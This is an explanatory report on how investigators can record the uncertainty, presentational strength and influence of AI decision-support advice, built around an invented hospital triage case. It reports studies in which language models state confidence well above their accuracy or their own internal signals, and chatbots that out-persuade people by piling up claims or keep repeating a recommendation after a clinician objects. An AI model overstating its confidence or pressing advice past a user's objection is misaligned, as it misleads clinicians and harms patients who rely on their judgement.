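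A confidence number can be well calibrated and still not help clinicians tell patients apart. If 81% of discharges are safe and the screen displays 81% for everyone, the ECE is zero, but the clinician can't tell which patients to worry about. Researchers measure the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, called discrimination, with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

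### The gap between displayed and supported uncertainty

For a single decision, the most useful figure is the displayed probability minus the observed accuracy in comparable past cases. In the invented example, the screen displayed 95% and the AI was right in 81% of past cases in that score band, so the gap is 14 percentage points.

An investigator needs both numbers. An investigator who saw only the displayed 95% might conclude that the clinician reasonably relied on a nearly certain tool, and never ask who decided to display that figure. Seeing only the 81%, the investigator might blame the clinician for accepting a 19% error rate that nobody had shown her. If the screen had displayed 81%, the investigator could ask instead whether the hospital should discharge patients at that level of risk.

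The gap is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of past cases. If 324 of 400 past cases were right, a standard 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 77% to 85%, which puts the gap between 10 and 18 points. If 17 of 21 were right, the accuracy is still 81%, but the interval runs from about 60% to 92%, and the gap could be from 3 to 35 points. The record should therefore give the counts as well as the percentage.

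The record should also preserve the performance data as they stood that night, for the same version of the model, because the supplier may recalibrate the tool a month later. Outcomes the hospital learns of afterwards belong in a separate, dated entry.

### When the screen uses words

Many screens show no number. To estimate the gap for a phrase, someone has to measure what probability readers assign to it, which varies widely between readers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) brings together older studies of such phrases. In one, people gave "likely" an average of 72%. In another, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%.

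Suppose the triage screen had read "Discharge is likely to be safe", and past cases supported a probability of 81%. If the average reader takes "likely" to mean 72%, the gap is minus 9 points, so the wording was slightly too cautious. The gap is minus 26 for a clinician who takes it to mean 55% and plus 4 for a colleague who takes it to mean 85%, so the same sentence could lead one to underestimate the tool's reliability and the other to overestimate it.

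"Possible" is even more ambiguous. In the benchmark used in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), which combines 20 studies of people, the average reading of "possible" is about 37%. Few readers give a figure close to that, because answers cluster near 0 and near 50%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood the word to mean anything from 17% to 89%. It also cites evidence that people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common, so "possible infection" and "possible heart attack" may not convey the same chance.

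Published averages are therefore only a starting point. A hospital could show the actual screen to a sample of its own clinicians and ask, "Out of 100 patients with this message, how many would be safe to send home?" It could then record the median and spread of the answers and compare both with the tool's performance. Graphics need the same test, since the ward managers misread the shaded forecast band.

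Asking a language model what the phrase means would be cheaper, but the answer could be biased. The 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. But they tended to assign higher probabilities than people, except to fixed points such as "impossible" and "certain". Their average for "possible" was about 51%.

### What readers infer from a language model's answer

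Readers also judge reliability from the rest of the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right, going only by its explanation. Each person rated answers to 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence figures that participants did not see, calculated from the model's token probabilities.

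In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, the researchers had the models write explanations of three lengths, saying they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". They analysed only the ratings where this wording happened to match the model's token-based confidence. The paper labels the third model GPT-4o, but the researchers used the smaller GPT-4o mini.

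| Model | ECE of token-based confidence | ECE of readers, ordinary explanations | ECE of readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

Readers of the ordinary explanations were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the token-based figures. The explanations left out uncertainty that was present in the models' own probabilities.

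Readers were more confident when they saw long explanations than short ones, and least confident when they saw only a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one 34. The extra words did not help readers spot errors, since the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. If the triage tool had displayed three paragraphs of reasoning, a log that kept only its confidence figure would omit text that probably made the advice more believable.

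The benefit of matched wording is less certain than it appears from the table. The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried gives an ECE of 0.203, still better than 0.264. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, and most participants knew little about the subjects, whereas an experienced clinician has other ways to notice a bad recommendation.

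*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar effect of hedging in a newer experiment with 210 people. Participants read messages from a "worker" that had received instructions for placing a puzzle piece, and rated how likely it was to have placed the piece correctly. On these puzzles, only 36% of pieces were placed correctly. Generic messages received an average rating of 77.6 out of 100, and hedged messages 56.1. Hedges also helped people tell right placements from wrong ones. The average ratings of right and wrong placements differed by 27.7 points with hedged messages and not at all with generic ones. But in an exploratory condition called "self-hedged", the difference was only 8.8 points. A hedge can make readers more doubtful overall without helping them much to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a record needs to include more than the fact that uncertainty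 language was present.

### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

Newer models more often give a confidence figure when asked, and several recent studies have checked these figures. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct.

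In one test, the models were most overconfident when they were most likely to be wrong. They received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at death, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from official US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five models marketed for reasoning and 0.48 for the others.

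Better models do not reliably solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, but five models scored worse than an honest guesser would (0.1875). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, although it was newer than many of the others. Some questions are deliberately odd, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, so the scores are weak evidence about medical advice.

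Good calibration on one task does not guarantee good calibration on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 when reading values from charts and was right 97.1% of the time. It was less accurate at finding and combining facts from financial documents, scoring 82.9% with only the relevant documents and 78.9% with irrelevant ones mixed in. The paper also reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The document test had just 41 questions, and Sánchez, who works for a private company, warns that some of the results depend on the grading method. Even so, the chart result alone is a poor basis for trusting the model's confidence about documents.

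A dermatology comparison is closer to the triage case. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), models gave their first diagnosis an average confidence of 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, with little variation between cases. These ratings correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' own confidence (0.05 to 0.18). When a model gave the maximum rating, its diagnosis matched one listed by at least one of three dermatologists in 67% of cases for the best model and 47% for the worst, though a match does not prove the diagnosis correct. A hospital that sent a doctor only the cases with low model confidence would miss many that the dermatologists found difficult.

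### Other doubts to record

An average calibration gap can hide a larger one for the patient's group. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026), Boie, Reis and colleagues gave six models 100 exam questions from each of 20 medical specialties. The average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Chance probably accounts for part of that difference because there were few questions per specialty. The record should still include error rates for the relevant subgroup if the deployer has them. If nobody has measured them, that is worth recording too.

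Missing data matter in the triage case because the troponin result was still outstanding at 02:14. Some software fills an empty field with a typical value, which for troponin would be a normal one. If the triage software did this, the 95% rested partly on a normal result that the laboratory never reported. An investigator needs to know which inputs were missing, what the software put in their place, and whether the screen showed this.

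Past performance is also a poor guide when an input falls outside the range the developer tested. A nurse may have typed a heart rate of 20 instead of 120, or the patient may be on dialysis when nobody in the test group was. The record should include any warning the software produced and whether it appeared on the screen. If the software did not check for such inputs, the absence of a warning does not show that the input was within the tested range.

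A recommendation is also uncertain when the tool ranked another option close behind it. Michael and colleagues asked models for a probability for every answer to a multiple-choice question, and a triage log could likewise record a probability for every option. A tool that gave discharge 52% and observation 46% came close to recommending observation, but someone who saw only "discharge" on the screen would not know that.

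Finally, the system's internal uncertainty may have been greater than what it displayed. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on difficult ten-option questions, which they answered correctly 16% to 29% of the time. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities on the same questions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal inside models that tracks accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Steering the stated confidence to follow that signal cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

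However, token probabilities are not always better than stated confidence. They produced lower (better) Brier scores for every model in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, but Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better in the three models they could compare. One reason is that a model may reason in writing before it answers. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of "C" as the answer is high whether or not the reasoning was sound. Many commercial suppliers also do not release token probabilities.

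The record should therefore show whether a measure of uncertainty existed on the night and who could have used it. If the software had calculated a score of 0.6 and the hospital had switched off the display of that score, the hospital withheld it from the clinician. The hospital would not have withheld the measure if only researchers with access to the model's internals could have extracted it.

### What one patient's outcome can show

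A supplier might object that the gap is not evidence about this patient. A 95% chance of a safe discharge allows for one bad outcome in 20, and hers may have been the one. The objection is correct as far as her outcome goes. Her heart attack does not prove that 95% was too high, because a single bad outcome can refute only a displayed chance of 100%. An uneventful night would not have proved the figure right either.

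But the gap was measured in 400 earlier patients and would have been the same if she had recovered. If the 95% figure had been accurate, about 20 of those 400 recommendations should have been wrong, give or take about 9. In the invented record, 76 were wrong. The investigator can conclude that the screen overstated how often the tool was right in such cases, and that the supplier or hospital could have known this before 02:14.

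Deciding which earlier patients count as comparable is harder, because the woman belongs to many groups at once. The tool might have been right for 81% of everyone in the score band, 85% of the women over 55 in it, and 70% of those with a blood test outstanding, which would make the gap 14, 10 or 25 points. Narrower groups resemble her more closely but contain fewer people, and no calculation can settle which group is the right one. After a bad outcome, the supplier and the patient's lawyer will each prefer the group that helps their case. A deployer can limit this by choosing the comparison groups before the tool goes into use, and by saving each group's accuracy and number of cases with every recommendation.

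## Recording how strongly the recommendation was presented

A log of the model's output and displayed uncertainty would be identical for two screens that present the same recommendation with different strength. For example, both screens could show the triage clinician a recommendation to discharge the patient, with 95% beside it. The first shows it as grey text in a side panel, and she has to open an order form and choose discharge herself. The second shows it in a green window that covers the patient's notes, with the discharge box already ticked, and she must type a reason to untick it.

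Most people would agree that the second screen presents the recommendation more strongly, but they would be judging several features at once. To check that judgement later, an investigator needs a log that lists the features separately.

| Component | What to log | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording | The exact text, including hedges and commands | "Discharge" or "Consider discharge" |
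| Colour, size and position | The style and screen coordinates of the advice and of the alternatives | A green banner above small grey text |
| Interruption | Whether the advice blocked other work, and what closed it | A window over the notes that stays until she clicks |
| Preselection | The option already ticked when the screen opened | A ticked discharge box |
| Order of alternatives | The options in the order displayed, and any that needed a click to appear | Discharge first, observation under "more options" |
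| Attached explanation | The full text, its length, and whether it was open or folded away | Three paragraphs on why she is low risk |
| Repetition | Each message that restates the advice, and whether the person had objected | A chatbot that repeats "discharge" after she mentions the missing blood test |
| Effort to override | The extra clicks, typing, approvals and waiting that declining takes | A compulsory reason and a consultant's signature |
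| Organisational pressure | The targets, reviews and penalties in force that day | A monthly list of clinicians who override most often |

The evidence that these components change decisions is mixed. Hedged wording made people trust a message less in the puzzle experiment described earlier, but they had no decision to make. Explanations hardly changed how much advice hospital staff accepted in the shift-planning test by Rollwagen and colleagues. Longer explanations did make readers more confident in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

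Preselection has large effects outside AI. For example, far more employees join a pension scheme when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up. A pop-up that interrupts the clinician makes her more likely to see the advice, but staff who get many pop-ups learn to close them unread. The log should therefore also count how many pop-ups she had already closed that shift.

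None of the AI experiments above isolated the effect of colour, position or the order of alternatives. A log can show that discharge was listed first, in a green box, but an investigator would need a separate test to determine what difference that made.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

A recommendation can change decisions even when the decision-maker already has the information it is based on. The clearest evidence comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), which uses a change in Kentucky's bail law as a natural experiment.

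Bail judges in Kentucky decide whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail before trial. From March 2011 to June 2013, court officers scored each defendant with the same checklist, adding points for risk factors such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge and could share the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

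A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. High-risk defendants got no recommendation. The scoring stayed the same, so a judge who already heard the risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. If recommendations work only by informing people, those judges' decisions should not have changed.

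Albright studied about 131,000 cases and first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the group with the recommendation, from a baseline of 31%.

The second comparison concerns defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points, whose predicted risk was nearly the same:

1. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to be free of money bail than those just above it.
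2. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points. Judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and more of the defendants just above the line had earlier felony convictions.
3. Subtracting the old gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

The law also required officers to discuss the risk level on every call, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who were now hearing the level for the first time. Albright could not check this because the court data do not show what the officer and judge discussed.

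Albright could measure the label's effect separately at the line between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The effect there was 9.9 points after the law and about 2 points smaller before it, which suggests that judges had been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. If the whole 6.5-point gap in step 2 came from the label, the label's full effect would be about 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8), and the extra use of labels after the law would explain 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The remaining 4.6 points are an increase of about 30%, so Albright puts the recommendation's own effect at 30–40% for cases near the line.

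If officers had ticked a box to show whether they mentioned the risk level, Albright could have counted those cases instead of estimating their share. The missing record would also be a problem for anyone investigating a single Kentucky decision, because a share can't be estimated from one case.

The study has other weaknesses. It has less than three months of data from before the law, so its estimate of the earlier gap is imprecise. The law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright had to leave those offences out. The recommendation came from the state legislature, which gave it more authority than a hospital's software would have. A further check supports the main result. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points among defendants on minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk.

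A judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", so a recommendation can have a large effect even when declining it takes almost no effort. The cut-off of 14 points was a policy choice. About 90% of defendants scored below it, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. A cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, so the same risk scores could have produced far fewer recommendations for release. A record should include the cut-off and who chose it.

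An earlier brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms using risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration rates. This doesn't contradict Albright's result, which measures a different outcome. A defendant who can afford to post the money leaves jail either way. The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations, which is a reason not to apply Albright's average to any one judge.

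### Advice as a costly default

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, propose that advice with no new information can change a decision because people treat it as a default and expect a mistake to be worse for them if they departed from it. A doctor may fear a complaint or an audit, or may feel worse about an error she made against advice.

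Their model has a safe action and a risky one. In the triage case, keeping the patient in is safe and discharging her is risky. Let *a* be the cost of keeping in a patient who would have been fine at home, and *b* the cost of discharging one who would not. A clinician who wants to minimise the expected cost discharges when she thinks the chance of a bad outcome is no higher than

a / (a + b)

If a wrong discharge is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary stay, *a* is 1, *b* is 19, and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

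Now the tool recommends discharge. If she keeps the patient in and the stay proves unnecessary, she faces an extra personal cost *d*, perhaps an awkward question about why she filled a bed against the tool's advice. Her threshold becomes

(a + d) / (a + b + d)

When *d* is 1, that is 2/21, or about 9.5%. A clinician who puts the patient's risk at 7% would keep the patient in hospital when working without the tool but discharge her when using it, even if the advice had not changed the clinician's estimate of the risk.

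If the tool instead advises keeping the patient in, and a wrong discharge against that advice carries an extra penalty *e*, the threshold becomes a / (a + b + e). When *e* is 20, the threshold falls to 2.5%, and the clinician keeps in patients she would otherwise have sent home.

In the model, a recommendation can change what the clinician believes about the patient, which improves decisions if the tool is informative. It can also change how much risk she will accept, which makes decisions worse on average. This second effect leads her to follow advice despite what she knows from examining the patient. It is strongest in difficult cases, where an error is likely whatever she does, and absent when she is certain of the answer. McLaughlin and Spiess show that decisions can be worse with a recommendation than without one.

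Albright explains the Kentucky result slightly differently. If a judge follows the recommendation and the released defendant commits a crime, the judge can blame the legislature, so the judge is held less responsible for the mistake. In the triage example, halving the blame for a wrong discharge reduces *b* from 19 to 9.5. The threshold becomes 1/10.5, or about 9.5%, which is the same threshold that adding *d* produced.

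An investigator who has only the decision cannot tell whether the clinician followed the tool's advice because they feared departing from it or because they took comfort in following it. The hospital's past incident reviews might help by showing whether managers criticised clinicians who kept patients in hospital against the tool's advice, or excused those who made an error by following it.

Outside pressure can also change how closely people follow the same advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that bail judges in competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This fits the model, since releasing the wrong person against advice hurts a judge more when voters are about to choose.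 The effect could occur without any change in how the recommendation was presented.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest, as one remedy, that the tool give no recommendation when it is unsure, so that the person decides without a default. A hospital that did this would need to log each time the tool withheld a recommendation and the rule it applied. Without that entry, an investigator could mistake a withheld recommendation for a software failure.

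The model is theoretical, and McLaughlin and Spiess did not measure *d* or *e* in any workplace. It also treats a recommendation as either present or absent, so it does not predict how much a ticked box or a compulsory reason would add to the pressure. It mainly helps an investigator explain how two identical screens can put different amounts of pressure on their users if one hospital punishes overrides and another doesn't.

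### Persuasion over a conversation

A chatbot can press its advice by writing more. The best recent evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiments, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

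Across the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by 13.9 points more than the control chat did. The figure for elite debaters, including four world champions, was 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers limited the AI's replies in some conversations to roughly human length and speed. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as debaters who had received extra coaching. Shorter conversations do not explain the drop, because the limited conversations lasted almost as many turns (6.4 on average, compared with 6.5).

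The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

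Confident language mattered much less. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the AI systems' advantage. A count of words like "definitely" would therefore be a poor measure of how strongly a chatbot presented its recommendation. The number of words and claims, and how quickly they arrived, would be better measures.

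The experiment does not show which of these affected persuasion. The limit changed length and speed together, and the number of claims was only correlated with persuasion. A persuader who makes more claims may also argue better in other ways.

It is harder to generalize from these results to a hospital. The participants were survey volunteers discussing public policy, with no training in the subject and no patient to examine. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). The researchers had also instructed the AI systems to persuade, which a hospital presumably would not do. But the effect extended to behavior as well as opinions. In a further experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI system gave 14.7 pence more on average than those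 who had talked to a professional fundraiser.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters little when someone acts on the conversation straight away, as a clinician does when she discharges a patient.

Suppose the triage tool is a chatbot that has recommended discharge, and the clinician types, "Second troponin isn't back yet." It gives eight reasons why the patient is low risk and recommends discharge again. She asks about the patient's age and gets six more reasons. A final log entry of "discharge recommended" would omit most of this pressure. The record should include the whole transcript with times, so that a reviewer can count the words, the claims and the restatements that followed an objection. It should also include the supplier's hidden instructions to the model, since an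 instruction to "resolve user hesitation" would change how a reviewer interprets every reply.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeating a recommendation adds anything beyond the claims that come with it. A transcript would at least let someone investigate that later.

### Targets outside the screen

Some pressure to follow a recommendation doesn't appear in the software. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with past patients and predicts how many days of nursing home care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in a 2023 series that the company expected staff to keep to those predictions.

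According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's "Denied by AI" series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later within 1%. STAT wrote in its summary accompanying the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* entry that employees who did not keep to the projections risked losing their jobs.

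Such a target is tight. If it applied to a case manager with 100 patients and an average projection of 20 days, the projected total would be 2,000 days. The case manager could exceed that total by 60 days at 3%, or by 20 days at 1%. A single patient who needed three weeks longer than predicted would use up the whole 1% allowance.

The case manager's screen could show "20 days" in plain grey text with either target in force, or with none. A screenshot would suggest that the recommendation was weakly presented, even though someone might lose their job for departing from the number. On McLaughlin and Spiess's account, the target increases the penalty for leaving the default without changing the advice.

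A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News (*Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*) that the algorithm helps plan a patient's care and does not make coverage decisions. That description and the reported targets could both be accurate, because a planning guide can become nearly binding when an employer measures staff against it.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that the company used AI instead.

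*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. The court also ordered the company to produce documents on nH Predict's goals and on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions. The court refused the plaintiffs' request for the tool's source code, data and rules. It thus treated pay and discipline records, but not the code, as relevant to who really decided.

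The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not ruled on whether nH Predict decides coverage, a question it left for a later stage. In May 2026, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for class certification, which determines whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of other patients. At a hearing on 1 September, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026), the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

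A deployer can collect this evidence before any lawsuit by keeping a dated list of every target, bonus, review and disciplinary rule that depends on agreement with the tool, along with the staff each one applies to. The list should also include approval rules, such as the supervisor's sign-off that child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, need for some overrides. Each decision record then needs only a reference to the version of the list in force that day. Informal pressure is harder to record, because a manager who says "try to stay close to the number" in a meeting may leave no document. Interviews with several members of staff would be better evidence of it than the policy file.

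### What CDS Hooks transmits

Hospitals already have a standard, CDS Hooks, with fields for some aspects of how strongly a recommendation is presented. Published by the health data standards body HL7, it lets patient record software request advice from an outside service at set moments, such as when a clinician opens a patient's record or signs an order. The service returns "cards", each containing short advice and sometimes suggestions that the clinician can accept with a click.

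Every card has an "indicator" of its urgency or importance. HL7 (2023) defines "info" as guidance that may be of interest, "warning" as urgent or highly relevant information that the clinician should consider, and "critical" as matters that need immediate attention. These values record how urgent the sender considers the content, not how strongly it was presented. If a supplier marks every card "critical", the hospital's logs will fill with advice that looks strong, however the cards appear on screen.

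The meaning of the codes has also changed. In an older edition, HL7 defined "critical" to mean that "the workflow should not be allowed to proceed", but the current definition does not call for blocking anything. An investigator who finds "critical" in a log needs to know which edition the software followed, because under the older edition the clinician might have been unable to continue until she dealt with the card.

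A second field, "isRecommended", marks a suggestion that the service prefers. If the triage tool offered both discharge and observation, it could set this field to "true" for discharge. When the clinician may choose only one suggestion, HL7 lets the service mark at most one as recommended.

The hospital's own software controls how these fields affect the display. It may use the indicator to choose a colour or sort the cards, and may highlight or preselect a recommended suggestion, but the standard does not require it to. One hospital could display a "warning" as a yellow strip in a side panel, and another could open a window that covers the order form. The supplier's log contains only "isRecommended: true", so the ticked discharge box on the triage screen could be the hospital's choice. The sent values show what the service requested or implied, but the hospital needs its own interface log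 or a screenshot to establish what the clinician saw.

The third part is a feedback message that the patient record software can send back to the service. It contains the card's identifier, the outcome and the time, and can include the suggestion the clinician accepted or her reason for overriding the advice. The service can supply a list of readable reasons for her to choose from. But the message has no field for the card's colour or position, whether discharge was preselected, or how long the card was visible.

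A supplier that studied only these messages might find that clinicians accept 90% of its recommendations and credit the model, when the hospital's software might have been ticking the box for them. To prevent this mistake, the hospital can store the card's identifier with its own record of the display, so that someone can later match the message sent, the screen and the response.

### Turning features into a measure

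The most direct way to record strength is as a vector, a list of separate values for a single presentation. For the stronger of the two triage screens, the vector might be: command wording, green, blocks the notes, discharge preselected, discharge first of two options, 110 words of explanation, no restatements, typed reason needed to decline, no target in force. Software can fill in most of these values, and another person can check them against a screenshot.

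A vector is awkward for comparison, however. A regulator that wants to know whether a supplier's screens have become pushier over a year can't easily read thousands of lists. The regulator would prefer an ordinal scale, a set of ranked levels such as:

- 0: information only, with no option favoured
- 1: a recommendation in neutral wording, with the alternatives equally easy to choose
- 2: a recommendation with one added form of pressure, such as a preselected box or an interruption
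- 3: several forms of pressure, or one that makes declining require someone else's approval

Trained raters or a language model can assign the levels. A single score makes it easier to find unusual cases, follow trends and set rules, such as requiring a safety committee's approval for a level 3 screen.

A single score also hides which features produced it. An interruption with nothing preselected and a quiet panel with a ticked box would both get level 2, though the first makes the clinician look and the second lets her discharge a patient without looking. The step from 1 to 2 need not have the same effect as the step from 2 to 3. If later research finds that ticked boxes matter and interruptions don't, a hospital can correct its old scores only if it still has the features behind them. It should therefore store the vector of features, calculate the score from it, and record which version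 of the scoring rules it used.

Before relying on such a scale, the hospital has to check that different people apply it the same way. Two raters would separately score the same sample of screens, which should include enough screens from every level. They should work from the screen as displayed and the list of targets in force. They should not know what the clinician decided or what happened to the patient, because a rater who knows about the heart attack may find the green banner more forceful.

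Simple agreement can mislead if most screens are alike. Suppose two raters divide 200 screens into "strong" and "not strong". Each calls 20 strong, but they agree on only 10 of those. They agree on 180 screens in all, or 90%. Two people who handed out the same numbers of labels at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

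κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.44 is much weaker agreement than you would expect from the 90% figure. For the four-level scale, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3. When the raters disagree, they should discuss why, rewrite the instructions and test them on new screens. If a language model does the scoring, its scores should be compared with human raters' scores in the same way, and again whenever the model or the interface changes.

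Good agreement between raters shows only that they share an interpretation. They might both give a red border a high score even if it has no effect on anyone.

The third measure is an experimental estimate of how much a presentation changes choices. The hospital could give clinicians simulated patients and decide at random whether the discharge box starts ticked. If clinicians discharged 84% of 300 patients when the box started ticked and 72% of 300 when it started unticked, the difference would be 12 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would be about 5 to 19 points if the cases were independent, and probably wider if each clinician handled many cases.

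This is the closest of the three to what an investigator wants, but it is also the most expensive, and its results apply only to the versions tested. A result from rested volunteers with simulated patients may not hold for a clinician at 02:14. The hospital should report results separately for correct and incorrect recommendations, because a ticked box that raises acceptance of both has a very different value from one that raises acceptance only of correct ones.

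The studies above don't supply a validated scale for the strength of a whole presentation. Albright compared cases with and without a recommendation, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted words and claims. CDS Hooks has three levels of urgency, but its published definitions don't tie them to any measured effect on decisions. A hospital that builds its own scale could validate it by choosing screens from each level, testing them as it tested the ticked box, and checking whether higher levels change clinicians' choices more. Until then, a score of 3 describes how the screen looked to the raters, and an investigation should not use it as a measure of the screen's effect on the clinician.

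## Recording the decision-maker's own judgement and response

However forcefully the screen presented a recommendation, an investigator still needs to know what the clinician would have decided without it. The agreement rate in the log doesn't show how many decisions the tool changed. Suppose the triage tool recommends discharge for 100 patients and clinicians discharge 90 of them, which the log records as 90% agreement. If they would have discharged 88 without the tool, it made very little difference. If they would have discharged only 50, it changed at least 40 decisions.

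The usual remedy is to record a baseline judgement. In the triage case it could work like this:

1. The software shows the clinician the patient's notes and test results but hides the recommendation.
2. She enters what she would do, how likely she thinks a serious heart problem is, and a short reason.
3. The software locks this entry, adds the time, and only then displays the recommendation.
4. She enters her final decision and a new estimate.

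If a clinician wrote "keep in until second troponin, 10%" at 02:11 and "discharge, 4%" at 02:14, the record would show that she had not planned from the start to send the patient home.

The baseline is useful only if the clinician could not have known the advice when she wrote it. A coloured dot on the ward list or a remark from a colleague can reveal it. A clinician who knows that advice is coming may also put little effort into her first answer, and a careless baseline makes the later change look as if the tool caused it. A new test result or a second look at the heart tracing can also change her mind between the two entries, so the software should log what she opened during that time.

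### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, researchers often measure the change with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the clinician first puts the risk at 10%, the tool displays 2%, and she settles on 4%. The weight of advice is (4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way towards the tool's figure. A weight of 0 means she didn't move, 1 means she adopted the tool's figure, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that ignores minus signs, so it would also give 0.75 if she had moved away from the tool's figure, to 16%.

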